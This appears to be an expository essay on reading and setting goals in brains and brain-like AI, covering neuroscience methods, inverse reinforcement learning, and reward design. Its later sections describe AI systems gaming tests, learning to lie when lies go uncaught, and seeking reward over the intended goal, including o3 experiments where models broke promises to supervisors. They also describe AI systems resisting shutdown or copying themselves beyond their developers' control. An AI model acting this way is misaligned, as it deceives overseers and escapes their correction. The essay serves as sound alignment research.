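The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, writing about radios, suggested that you understand a device if you can repair a broken one. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) mentions a stricter test, which requires describing part of a brain so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. But an engineer could pass even that test by matching the part's inputs and outputs, without knowing what it contributes to a person's wishes.

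Marr's three levels help show what is missing. At the computational level, an adding machine's task is addition. At the algorithmic level, it might add the digits in each column, starting on the right, and carry any tens to the next column. At the physical level, it might do this with cogwheels or transistors. Someone who knows where every transistor is and how it works has a complete physical description, but still has to work out the other two levels, which follow from it in principle.

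To change a motive, engineers need all three levels, because they have to know what a circuit is for, how it works and which neurons make it up.

### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience can work out the other levels from the physical one. They studied the MOS 6502 instead of an animal. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an early Atari games console. Because engineers understand it at every level, Jonas and Kording could check their results.

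Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the inside through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from that map can run real games while recording the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore had far better data on the chip than anyone has on a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

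They began with the equivalent of brain damage, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of the three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For another 200 transistors, disabling any one stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one.

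No transistor is specific to a particular game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, and a game fails without it if the game needs that operation to start. The results probably wouldn't carry over to other games. A neuroscientist who got these results from an animal might still conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong.

Neuroscientists also study what makes a neuron active. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording show in detail have no direct role in controlling it. The two were probably related because both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

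Other methods gave some true results and some false ones. An algorithm that sorts components by their wiring found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one. A statistical analysis correctly found that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which stores results. In the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from a chip to a brain. Neurons have many more inputs than transistors, and evolution doesn't design things the way engineers do. They also think the same methods could have worked better. If the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game, the effects of damaging it would have been easier to interpret. If they had started with a theory that chips contain adders, they could have looked for them.

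Research on innate drives partly meets these conditions. Liu's team studied a single drive, the urge for company in mice, and could switch it on. Disabling a transistor, by contrast, shows only that a game won't run without it. If Byrnes is right that the hypothalamus consists of many small circuits with separate jobs, these methods should work better there than in the cortex, where the same neurons may contribute to many thoughts.

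### The worm

Researchers can simulate the chip from its wiring because they know exactly what a transistor does. Biologists have tried to do the same with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They have had a nearly complete map of its connections since 1986.

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes the attempts that followed. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, aimed to model the whole animal but ran short of data. David Dalrymple, working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project a year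 later, and the problem was still open in 2025.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that these failures show a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They compared the responses with the predictions of a model based on the worm's wiring and standard assumptions about how neurons behave.

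Pairs of neurons that the wiring model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the others, but the model poorly predicted how strongly each neuron would respond. Randi and colleagues found that its R² was below 0, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average response every time.

One reason is that a map of synapses doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. One of the worm's neurons, for example, has the machinery to inhibit a partner but excites it, because it also releases small proteins called neuropeptides. These can drift through the surrounding fluid to neurons that have no synapse with the sender. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this "wireless" signalling and finds a dense network. When Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in mutant worms that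 lack much of this signalling, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, but still not well.

A later model makes the wiring look much more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model with connections only where the worm has synapses. The strengths of those connections were fitted to recordings of worms whose neurons researchers had stimulated. The same stimulation doesn't always produce the same response, so no model could predict the responses perfectly. In worms left out of the fitting, this model's predictions matched the responses 92% as well as repeated responses matched each other. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have didn't improve the predictions.

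The two results differ on how much the wireless signals matter, perhaps because the fitted strengths already include some of their effects. Both indicate that the wiring alone isn't enough, since the successful model also needed recordings of how the neurons respond to stimulation. Such recordings are feasible in a worm, but nobody can stimulate each neuron in a human brain in turn and record all the rest.

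Models of the worm's behaviour have also improved. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) combines wiring with recordings to reproduce the neural activity behind the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. According to Peking University, BAAIWorm connects a simulated nervous system to a body with 96 muscles that moves through a virtual environment. But Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm "limited and often inaccurate". So researchers can now predict much of what a worm's neurons do and reproduce some of its movements, but they don't have a virtual worm that behaves like a real one.

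Even an accurate virtual worm might not reveal much about what makes nervous systems capable. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small module that read their output. On several test tasks, networks with randomised wiring often did better than the real connectomes. The results depended heavily on the setup, and a worm's wiring may be poorly suited to tasks the worm never faces. Still, the wiring can be very important for predicting a worm's behaviour without being a design that engineers would want to copy.

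The worm also shows why engineers can't just label each neuron with its function. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded activity across the brains of freely moving worms and worked out which aspects of behaviour each neuron represented. What some neurons represented changed with the worm's state. If this happens in a worm with 302 neurons, a human neuron that seems to represent a friend's welfare on one occasion may well represent something else on another.

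### A short recipe and a long result

A complete description of the games chip would still not describe the games, because the chip reads its instructions from memory. The same circuits run Donkey Kong or Pitfall depending on what the memory contains. People are similar to some extent, since the genome builds the brain but much of what the brain stores comes from experience.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that neuroscience can hope for only some kinds of explanation. In their view, people understand something only if they can describe it compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, the network's knowledge is in millions of connection strengths. Researchers can inspect all of them, yet Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can explain how such a network decides that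 a picture shows a cat.

Games differ in how well a few rules can capture good play. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable choices, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. A rule that excluded half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. A network that plays Go well must contain many patterns that no short rule captures.

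Ordinary life is probably harder to summarise than Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a brain has to learn them one by one. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a lot about each.

The learning procedure could be much simpler than the brain it produces. Lillicrap and Kording, like Byrnes, note that the genome's size limits how much innate detail a brain can have, so they hope that its learning rules and anatomy can be described compactly. They therefore want neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works.

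Some neuroscientists hope for a description in between, like the physics of gases, which lets a physicist predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. But each neuron may be unique, and its connections can reflect events from years ago.

They don't claim to have proved that no short description exists. Brains may be more modular than artificial networks and so easier to describe, and a future AI might understand networks that people can't. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) also suggests that researchers could find more compact descriptions of trained networks, since only certain sets of connection strengths work well. But for now, a short account of a network covers its design, objective and learning rule,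 and reproducing the network's abilities also requires suitable training data.

Learned motives pose the same problem. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest dividing human values by origin. Some come from reward systems that all mammals share, such as those for fear, play and care. Some are human elaborations of these, such as attachment to groups and the habit of giving gifts. Others come from thousands of years of culture and argument. A circuit for care might have a fairly short description, but a commitment to free speech or to a particular religion probably doesn't, because it depends on concepts and experiences that differ from person to person.

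A goal can, however, be much easier to describe than the knowledge needed to pursue it. The rules for who wins at Go are much shorter than a description of how to play well. Lillicrap and Kording's argument therefore doesn't show that human goals are as complicated as human knowledge. But even a goal that is easy to state can be hard to find in a brain, because most human goals refer to learned concepts. To find the goal "I want my daughter to be happy" in a parent's brain, researchers would have to find the parent's concepts of this daughter and of happiness, which are spread over connections that differ from those in any other brain.

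A designer who wants to give an AI an entirely new goal could ignore what people have learned and start with the short recipe. The AI would then learn its own concepts, and the designer would have to work out what those mean before being able to check which goal the AI had acquired.

### Three agents that behave alike

Researchers could try to avoid the brain's complexity by inferring goals from behaviour, as people do all the time. AI researchers have a formal version of this called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour, whereas the inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. Here the reward function represents what the agent wants, not the signal that trained it.

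Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the question. They divide an agent into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy, π, which gives the action the agent would take in every possible situation:

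p(R) = π

An observer can see an agent's policy π but has to infer both its planner p and its reward function R. Many pairs of p and R give the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10.

Suppose Maria always chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and choose sensibly. She may prefer coffee but always pick what she likes least. Or she may have no preference and drink tea out of habit.

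| Explanation | Value of tea to Maria | Value of coffee to Maria | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Lowest value | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Fixed habit | Tea |

A waiter who wanted to please Maria should bring tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational, and needn't worry if she is indifferent. Watching her for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including ones that never occur, and the problem remains. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner, −p, that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. If the opposite planner gets the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

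(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually reject absurd ones, doesn't rule out the absurd-sounding anti-rational explanation. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a sensible explanation into its anti-rational opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length.

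The indifferent explanation is even harder to reject. Its program needs only the agent's policy and a short instruction to follow it whatever the reward. Any other explanation also has to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter. A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.

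The point about minus signs holds in any reasonable programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They can't prove it because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they couldn't have learned from observation alone. One is presumably that people usually try to get what they want, which is enough to dismiss the anti-rational Maria. That assumption helps less with ordinary irrationality. If a dieter eats a cake, observers may disagree about whether the dieter wanted the cake more than the diet or gave in to temptation. Such judgements vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about which of their own choices were rational.

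### What looking inside can add

Neuroscientists can study the mechanism that produces behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility in an appendix about a game of poker.

Opposite goals can lead to the same action. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, and he is betting confidently. Alice can fold, which means giving up, or call, which means the better hand wins the money. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the two cards he needs.

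If Alice were a computer program, we could settle the matter by reading her code. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

Experiments on animals can sometimes make a similar distinction. Greenstreet's team studied a repetition system in the striatum, and a mouse that relied on it would resemble the indifferent Maria. By switching that system off, the team could tell how much a mouse's choices depended on it, which would be very hard to learn from behaviour alone.

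But Alice's code is easy to read only because somebody gave its variables helpful names. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even then, we must be confident that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that. Neurons have no names, so researchers have to work out what they represent from when they are active and what happens when they are switched on or off. This evidence can be misleading, as it was for the transistors that seemed to track brightness.

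Identifying the neurons involved in a motivation is easiest for innate drives, such as a mouse's urge for company, because many of their inputs come from outside the brain, where experimenters can control them. A person's loyalty to a friend is harder to study because it depends on learned concepts, and experimenters can't quickly create or end a friendship to see which neurons change.

Some uncertainty about a person's goals would remain even if every neuron had a correct label. A complete model of the brain of a smoker who wants to quit would include both the craving and the wish to stop, and could predict when the smoker would light the next cigarette. But it wouldn't determine whether smoking is one of the smoker's goals or a mistake that interferes with them. Somebody would first have to choose what counts as a goal, for example whatever the smoker would endorse after careful thought.

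An emulation would inherit both the craving and the wish, so its makers could leave the question open. Engineers who wanted to edit human motives before building them into an AI would have to answer it to decide which motives to keep. Someone inventing a new goal for a brain-like AI would avoid the question, and would know exactly what the reward function computed because they wrote it. But the concepts and plans the AI learned would be unlabeled, like the neurons in a brain.

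## Setting a new goal in an agent whose code is fully known

Suppose neuroscientists have worked out how the brain learns, engineers have turned that into software, and programmers can write any reward function they like. For some purposes this would be enough. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a program like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns board games. If it gets +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing, it gets better at winning. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, it gets better at a different game, in which the aim is to lose.

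Othello is an easy case because its rules define exactly what counts as winning, whereas most of what people want from an AI has no such definition. Byrnes doesn't know of any good plan for making a controlled AGI, meaning one that reliably pursues an aim its designer chose, and he doesn't think anyone else has one.

### Rewards that leave something out

Byrnes's bank-balance AI goes wrong because its reward function doesn't penalize hacking. Its programmers could add a penalty for hacking, then another for fraud, and so on. But they want the AI to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of, and those include loopholes. Byrnes argues that there is no principled difference between a loophole and the kind of solution they want. An AI rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may write excellent code, or it may replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

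A penalty also applies only when somebody notices the offence, so a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying, as Byrnes points out. An AI that has failed at a task might get 0 for admitting it, 10 for a lie that its supervisors believe and −50 for a lie that they catch. If they catch one lie in five, lying earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average, so the AI learns to be honest. If the AI becomes a better liar and they catch only one in ten, lying earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the AI learns to lie under the same reward function. A penalty of 500 would help, but lying would still earn more than honesty on average once the supervisors caught fewer than about one lie in fifty.

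Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the AI outwardly does and what happens as a result. He thinks nearly all the reward functions in the AI literature are like this. Curiosity is an exception, because it depends on what the AI has failed to predict. He thinks any behaviourist reward function would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances not to. A reward function with access to the AI's thoughts could penalise the intention to deceive, even if nobody caught the lie, but its programmers would first have to find that intention inside the AI.

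An incomplete goal is more dangerous if it concerns the distant future. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long project, so an AI with such a project has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes says this convergence isn't inevitable, since an AI with no preferences about the future would have no such reason. But he expects such an AI to achieve very little, and its makers to lose out to a less cautious company.

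### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward function can produce the wrong goal. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent in the video game CoinRun for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure in medicine, where a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

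Training that uses only reward can't correct this, because both goals earn the same reward. If the coin is worth 10 points and is at the right-hand end of all 1,000 training levels, an agent that wants the coin can earn 10,000 points, and so can an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end. If the designers put the coin somewhere else in 20 of the levels, the agent that ignores it loses up to 200 points, so training can begin to distinguish the two goals.

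This works for CoinRun because the designers can see what the agent confused with the coin. An agent that is supposed to help its users could instead learn to agree with them, seek their thanks or finish tasks quickly. Its designers would have to think of each alternative and create situations where it earns less reward than real help.

Better knowledge of the learning process might show which alternative goals to worry about. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stood out drove what the agents did. A designer could therefore try to make the intended goal the most noticeable thing in training. That seems feasible when the goal is a coin, but a person's welfare is rarely the most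 noticeable thing in a scene, and what stands out to a network may not stand out to its designer.

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of the problem come from people. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug very highly, but they decide using their learned value function, which scores taking it as bad. Because they never take the drug, the reward never changes that value function. People already addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, and Byrnes describes this as essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

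This is an excellent decision for the person, but for a designer who wrote the reward function, it is an example of an agent that rejected the function and then altered it. The reward arrives only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to a computer that its designers don't control.

### Agents that aim at the grader

An agent that understands how its training works could have another goal, which is to get high scores from its grader, the process that evaluates its outputs. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeker has some representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

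Moving the coin doesn't reveal a reward-seeker. The agent that runs to the right loses points when the coin is elsewhere, but a reward-seeker works out what the new level rewards and does that. As long as it predicts the grader correctly, it scores as well as an agent with the intended goal.

Language models are a good test of whether this happens. Their makers can read every connection strength, know the learning rule exactly and wrote the rewards. Engineers with a fully understood brain-like AI would be in much the same position. Even so, language models' makers can't look up a model's goal in its code.

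Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, instead experimented on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. The team then changed what each version believed about its grader by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks.

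The first tests used harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers gave the grader and the users opposing preferences because, in early trials, a model taught only what one party wanted often inferred that others wanted the same. A model trying to serve users then looked like one trying to please the grader.

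Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, the gaps changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The team then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter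 account, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

The differences between the percentages are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise much more often than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

The team also checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three models to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained an open model to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for that model and 33 for the original.

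This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards, at least in programming and similar work. It doesn't show that reward was o3's final goal, because the method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader for another reason, such as to avoid being changed. The results also don't show how o3 behaved after safety training. But the late version often did what it thought the grader wanted when it believed that its developers wanted something else, whereas a designer of goals needs a model to do what its developers want.

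### Why training spreads some traits

Researchers have begun to work out mathematically when this should happen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows its approach from population genetics. In the training method it describes, a model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens whatever produced the answers that scored above the group's average. The push that a behaviour receives from each batch of answers is

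Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those answers score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If the constant is 1, a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 gets a push of 0.02. One that appears in half of the answers gets a larger push, 0.05, with an advantage of only 0.1. A rare trick can therefore pay very well and still spread slowly at first, then speed up as it becomes more common.

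The Beam team found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage, better predicted how it would spread than frequency alone did. A designer could use this to look for dangerous behaviours that were still rare but had a high advantage. However, the designer would need to know what to look for, and a model that does the right thing to get a high score from its grader gives the same answers as one that does it for the intended reason.

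*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to help developers find and address the pressures that spread unwanted traits.

Variety in training may favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* supports this with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. A simple example shows why this could happen. If an agent practises one game 10,000 times, training has 10,000 chances to strengthen a trick that works only in that game. If the agent practises 100 games 100 times each, training has only 100 chances to strengthen each such trick, but it can still have 10,000 chances to strengthen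 the habit of working out what earns points.

This makes the remedy for CoinRun less attractive. Designers add variety so that an agent can't confuse the coin with the right-hand end of the level, but the same variety may favour an agent that cares about neither and just wants the points. This prediction comes from a toy model. The o3 experiment didn't test it, because the experiment compared stages of a single training run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

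### Learning that continues after release

Developers could try to test for all these problems and release an AI only after it passed. Passing would be more convincing if the AI then stayed the same, but a brain-like AI would keep learning, as people do. Its concepts would change, and its value function would change with the rewards it received in its new surroundings.

Suppose part of the AI's motivation depends on a group of artificial neurons that represents "the user is better off". After a year of new experience, the same neurons might represent "the user has stopped complaining". If the designers had frozen the link between those neurons and the AI's motivation, the AI would now pursue the wrong thing. Letting the link adjust would require the designers to keep supplying correct examples for it to learn from, including in situations they had never seen.

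Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a helpful AI might solve this problem itself. If it wanted to help people, it would want its own errors corrected, so a goal that was roughly right would tend to improve. Byrnes doubts this because if the AI's idea of what it means for a person to want something has shifted, it will check itself against the shifted idea and find nothing wrong.

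Engineers could also examine the AI as it changes. Byrnes supports this kind of research, known as interpretability, but thinks it wouldn't be enough by itself. Even if people could understand any one of the AI's concepts with enough effort, the AI would have millions, and they would keep changing. A company that repeatedly stopped its AI to study it might also lose business to one that didn't.

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an AI design in which part of the motivation never changes. The AI uses a learned world model to predict the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. Some of the cost comes from a fixed "intrinsic cost" module, which works like pain or hunger. The rest comes from a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

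One advantage of the fixed module is that learning can't alter it. Another is that the AI can apply it to an imagined outcome, so it could reject a terrible plan before acting. But the critic, in effect a value function with the sign reversed, can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. Somebody also has to decide what the fixed module should measure. Byrnes calls LeCun's discussion of this "cursory and flawed", though he gives LeCun credit for having a proposal, since most researchers in the field don't have one.

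Connecting the module to the rest of the AI is also difficult. To judge an imagined outcome, the module has to read the AI's world model, which is learned. The fixed module would therefore have to read an encoding that changes over time and that didn't yet exist when the designers wrote the module.

### Why nobody can type in "care about people"

Before training, a brain-like AI has no concept of a person. Its source code contains a procedure for learning, and the concept appears later as a pattern in millions of connection strengths, at a location nobody can predict. A reward function can refer to things ordinary software can detect, such as a bank balance or a key press, but it can't refer to a pattern that has no name and doesn't exist yet. Byrnes thinks that the same problem arises for the brain's innate drives and that learned predictors solve it, and he suggests that programmers try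 something similar.

In his proposal, the AI watches a lot of video, and people label the moments that show humans flourishing. A predictor learns to reproduce the labels from the AI's internal activity. If the AI has a concept of human flourishing, the predictor should depend mostly on that concept, and partly on related ones such as happiness and love. The programmers then freeze the predictor and reward the AI for each thought in proportion to how strongly the predictor responds.

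Byrnes thinks this could plausibly attach motivation to roughly the right concept. But the result would be a loose bundle of associations, and a powerful AI would search for whatever matched it best. The AI might stop society from ever changing, because any change would make the match worse. It might even replace people with an endless version of The Sims, a computer game about simulated households. Byrnes doesn't know how likely such outcomes are, and thinks the future might also be pretty good.

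Honesty is harder to teach this way than flourishing. The designers want the AI to be unwilling to deceive people, but a video of Alice deceiving Bob might only teach it to dislike scenes that contain deception. One of Byrnes's readers suggested using labelled videos of the AI's own actions. To make them, the programmers would have to let the AI act before they could trust it, and they could label only the lies they noticed.

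A designer could use several predictors, for example one for honesty, one for keeping humans in control and one for the task. Adding up their scores would be risky. If one plan scores 0.9 on all three, and another scores 0 on honesty, 0 on human control and 5 on the task, the second plan wins by 5 to 2.7. Requiring at least 0.8 on every measure would rule out the second plan but not the first.

With strict enough limits, no plan would pass and the AI would do nothing. Byrnes considers that a safe failure, but he expects developers to relax the limits until the AI became useful, and nobody knows whether enough caution would remain. It would help if the AI stopped to ask its supervisor when a situation was unlike anything in its training. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect such situations, but much less optimistic that people could understand what the AI was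 thinking about when it stopped. If the AI instead asked because it wanted to, that wish would be one more learned concept, which might not cover a drunk supervisor or an AI that asked leading questions.

Other researchers hope to find the AI's concepts directly. John Wentworth thinks many useful concepts are natural, meaning that the same information appears in many places. For example, light levels all over a town rise and fall together, so any good learner should discover something like "daytime". If human values depend on such concepts, an AI's versions of those concepts should resemble ours, which would make them easier to find. An AI seems more likely to share our concept of daytime than our concept of honesty, which leaves fewer obvious traces.

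Byrnes also considers matching the AI's concepts to a large database of human-labelled concepts. He is somewhat encouraged that software can learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences, apparently because the languages have a similar structure. But he expects the match to be imprecise, with many gaps, and doesn't see how it could prove what an AI was trying to do.

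Designers can now use a language model to do the scoring, which is more practical. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* notes that AI companies already write down the behaviour they want and have a language model use that text to produce rewards. A programmer can type "care about people" into a reward function, and the language model will interpret it fairly well. This is progress on writing the reward, but the AI in training still receives only a score, and it may learn to care either about people or about how the language model assesses it.

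### Does the good behaviour of language models carry over?

More optimistic people can point out that language models already follow most instructions sensibly. A model asked to remove the memory leaks from a file of code could satisfy the request by deleting everything in the file, but it almost never does. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the values that the company's Claude 3 Opus would reach after full reflection slightly more than those of a typical human, but he remains very worried about future models.

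An OpenAI experiment also provides direct evidence that developers can train for good character. It used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations designed to encourage honesty, fairness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had used the same amount of computing without this training. The new model did better on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. If a modest amount of such training improves behaviour in situations it didn't cover, current methods might be enough.

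Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They got similar results with one model but much weaker results with others, perhaps because their data weren't good enough or because the newer models had less room to improve. Højmark and colleagues also describe a limitation of benchmarks, which is that a model whose goal is to please its grader may do very well on a test of honesty because it can detect that the test rewards honesty.

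Byrnes accepts that language models can arguably follow common-sense instructions, but he attributes this to how they learn. They get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and people who write about fixing a file don't usually delete it. A brain-like AI would get its abilities by pursuing rewards, so he thinks its designers can't expect the same good sense from it. He also thinks imitation limits what a model can work out for itself, which would give developers a reason to abandon imitation.

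The same reader who described language models as graders disagreed with Byrnes about this. In the reader's view, imitation gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning then selects among them and is mostly responsible for alignment. The Beam team's results fit both views. A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but some traits became far more or far less common.

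Byrnes's distinction fits the early chatbots better than the latest models, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. If imitation makes these models sensible, more reinforcement learning should make them less so. The o3 run suggests that this can happen when the rewards are for ability alone, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that rewarding good character can make a model more sensible. The effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of rewards, and Byrnes's argument is too pessimistic if it implies that reinforcement learning always makes a model worse.

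But both experiments started with models that had already learned from human writing what honesty is and how honest people behave. The rewards only had to strengthen some of those patterns. A brain-like AI that began with random connections would have no such patterns, so its rewards would have to create the motive as well as select it. This is a good reason not to treat the rewards' success in language models as evidence that they would work in a brain-like AI.

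Some researchers doubt the success itself. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a model that chats with users, and apologises for its mistakes, doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares it to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted peace and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases this mainly on his own experience with recent models, which is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is a sensible warning against judging a model's goals by what it says about them.

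Researchers could test Byrnes's view more directly by giving OpenAI's rewards to an agent that had never learned from human writing and seeing whether it came to care about people or about its grader. They would need a new way to measure this, because Højmark's method changes a model's beliefs by training it on documents, and this agent couldn't read.

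## Copying and editing human social drives

Newborn babies can't read, but they have innate drives that tend to produce some concern for other people, given a suitable childhood. If neuroscientists worked out how those drives operate, engineers could copy them into a brain-like AI and leave out the drives behind cruelty. They then wouldn't have to invent from scratch a reward function that produces kindness.

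Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, argues that human drives are a sensible place to start. If people can bring about a good future, then an AI that is sufficiently like a person probably can too, and if they can't, the outlook is bad whatever engineers build. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that expectations about the safety of human-level AI should be based on humans and other animals, the only general intelligences that exist.

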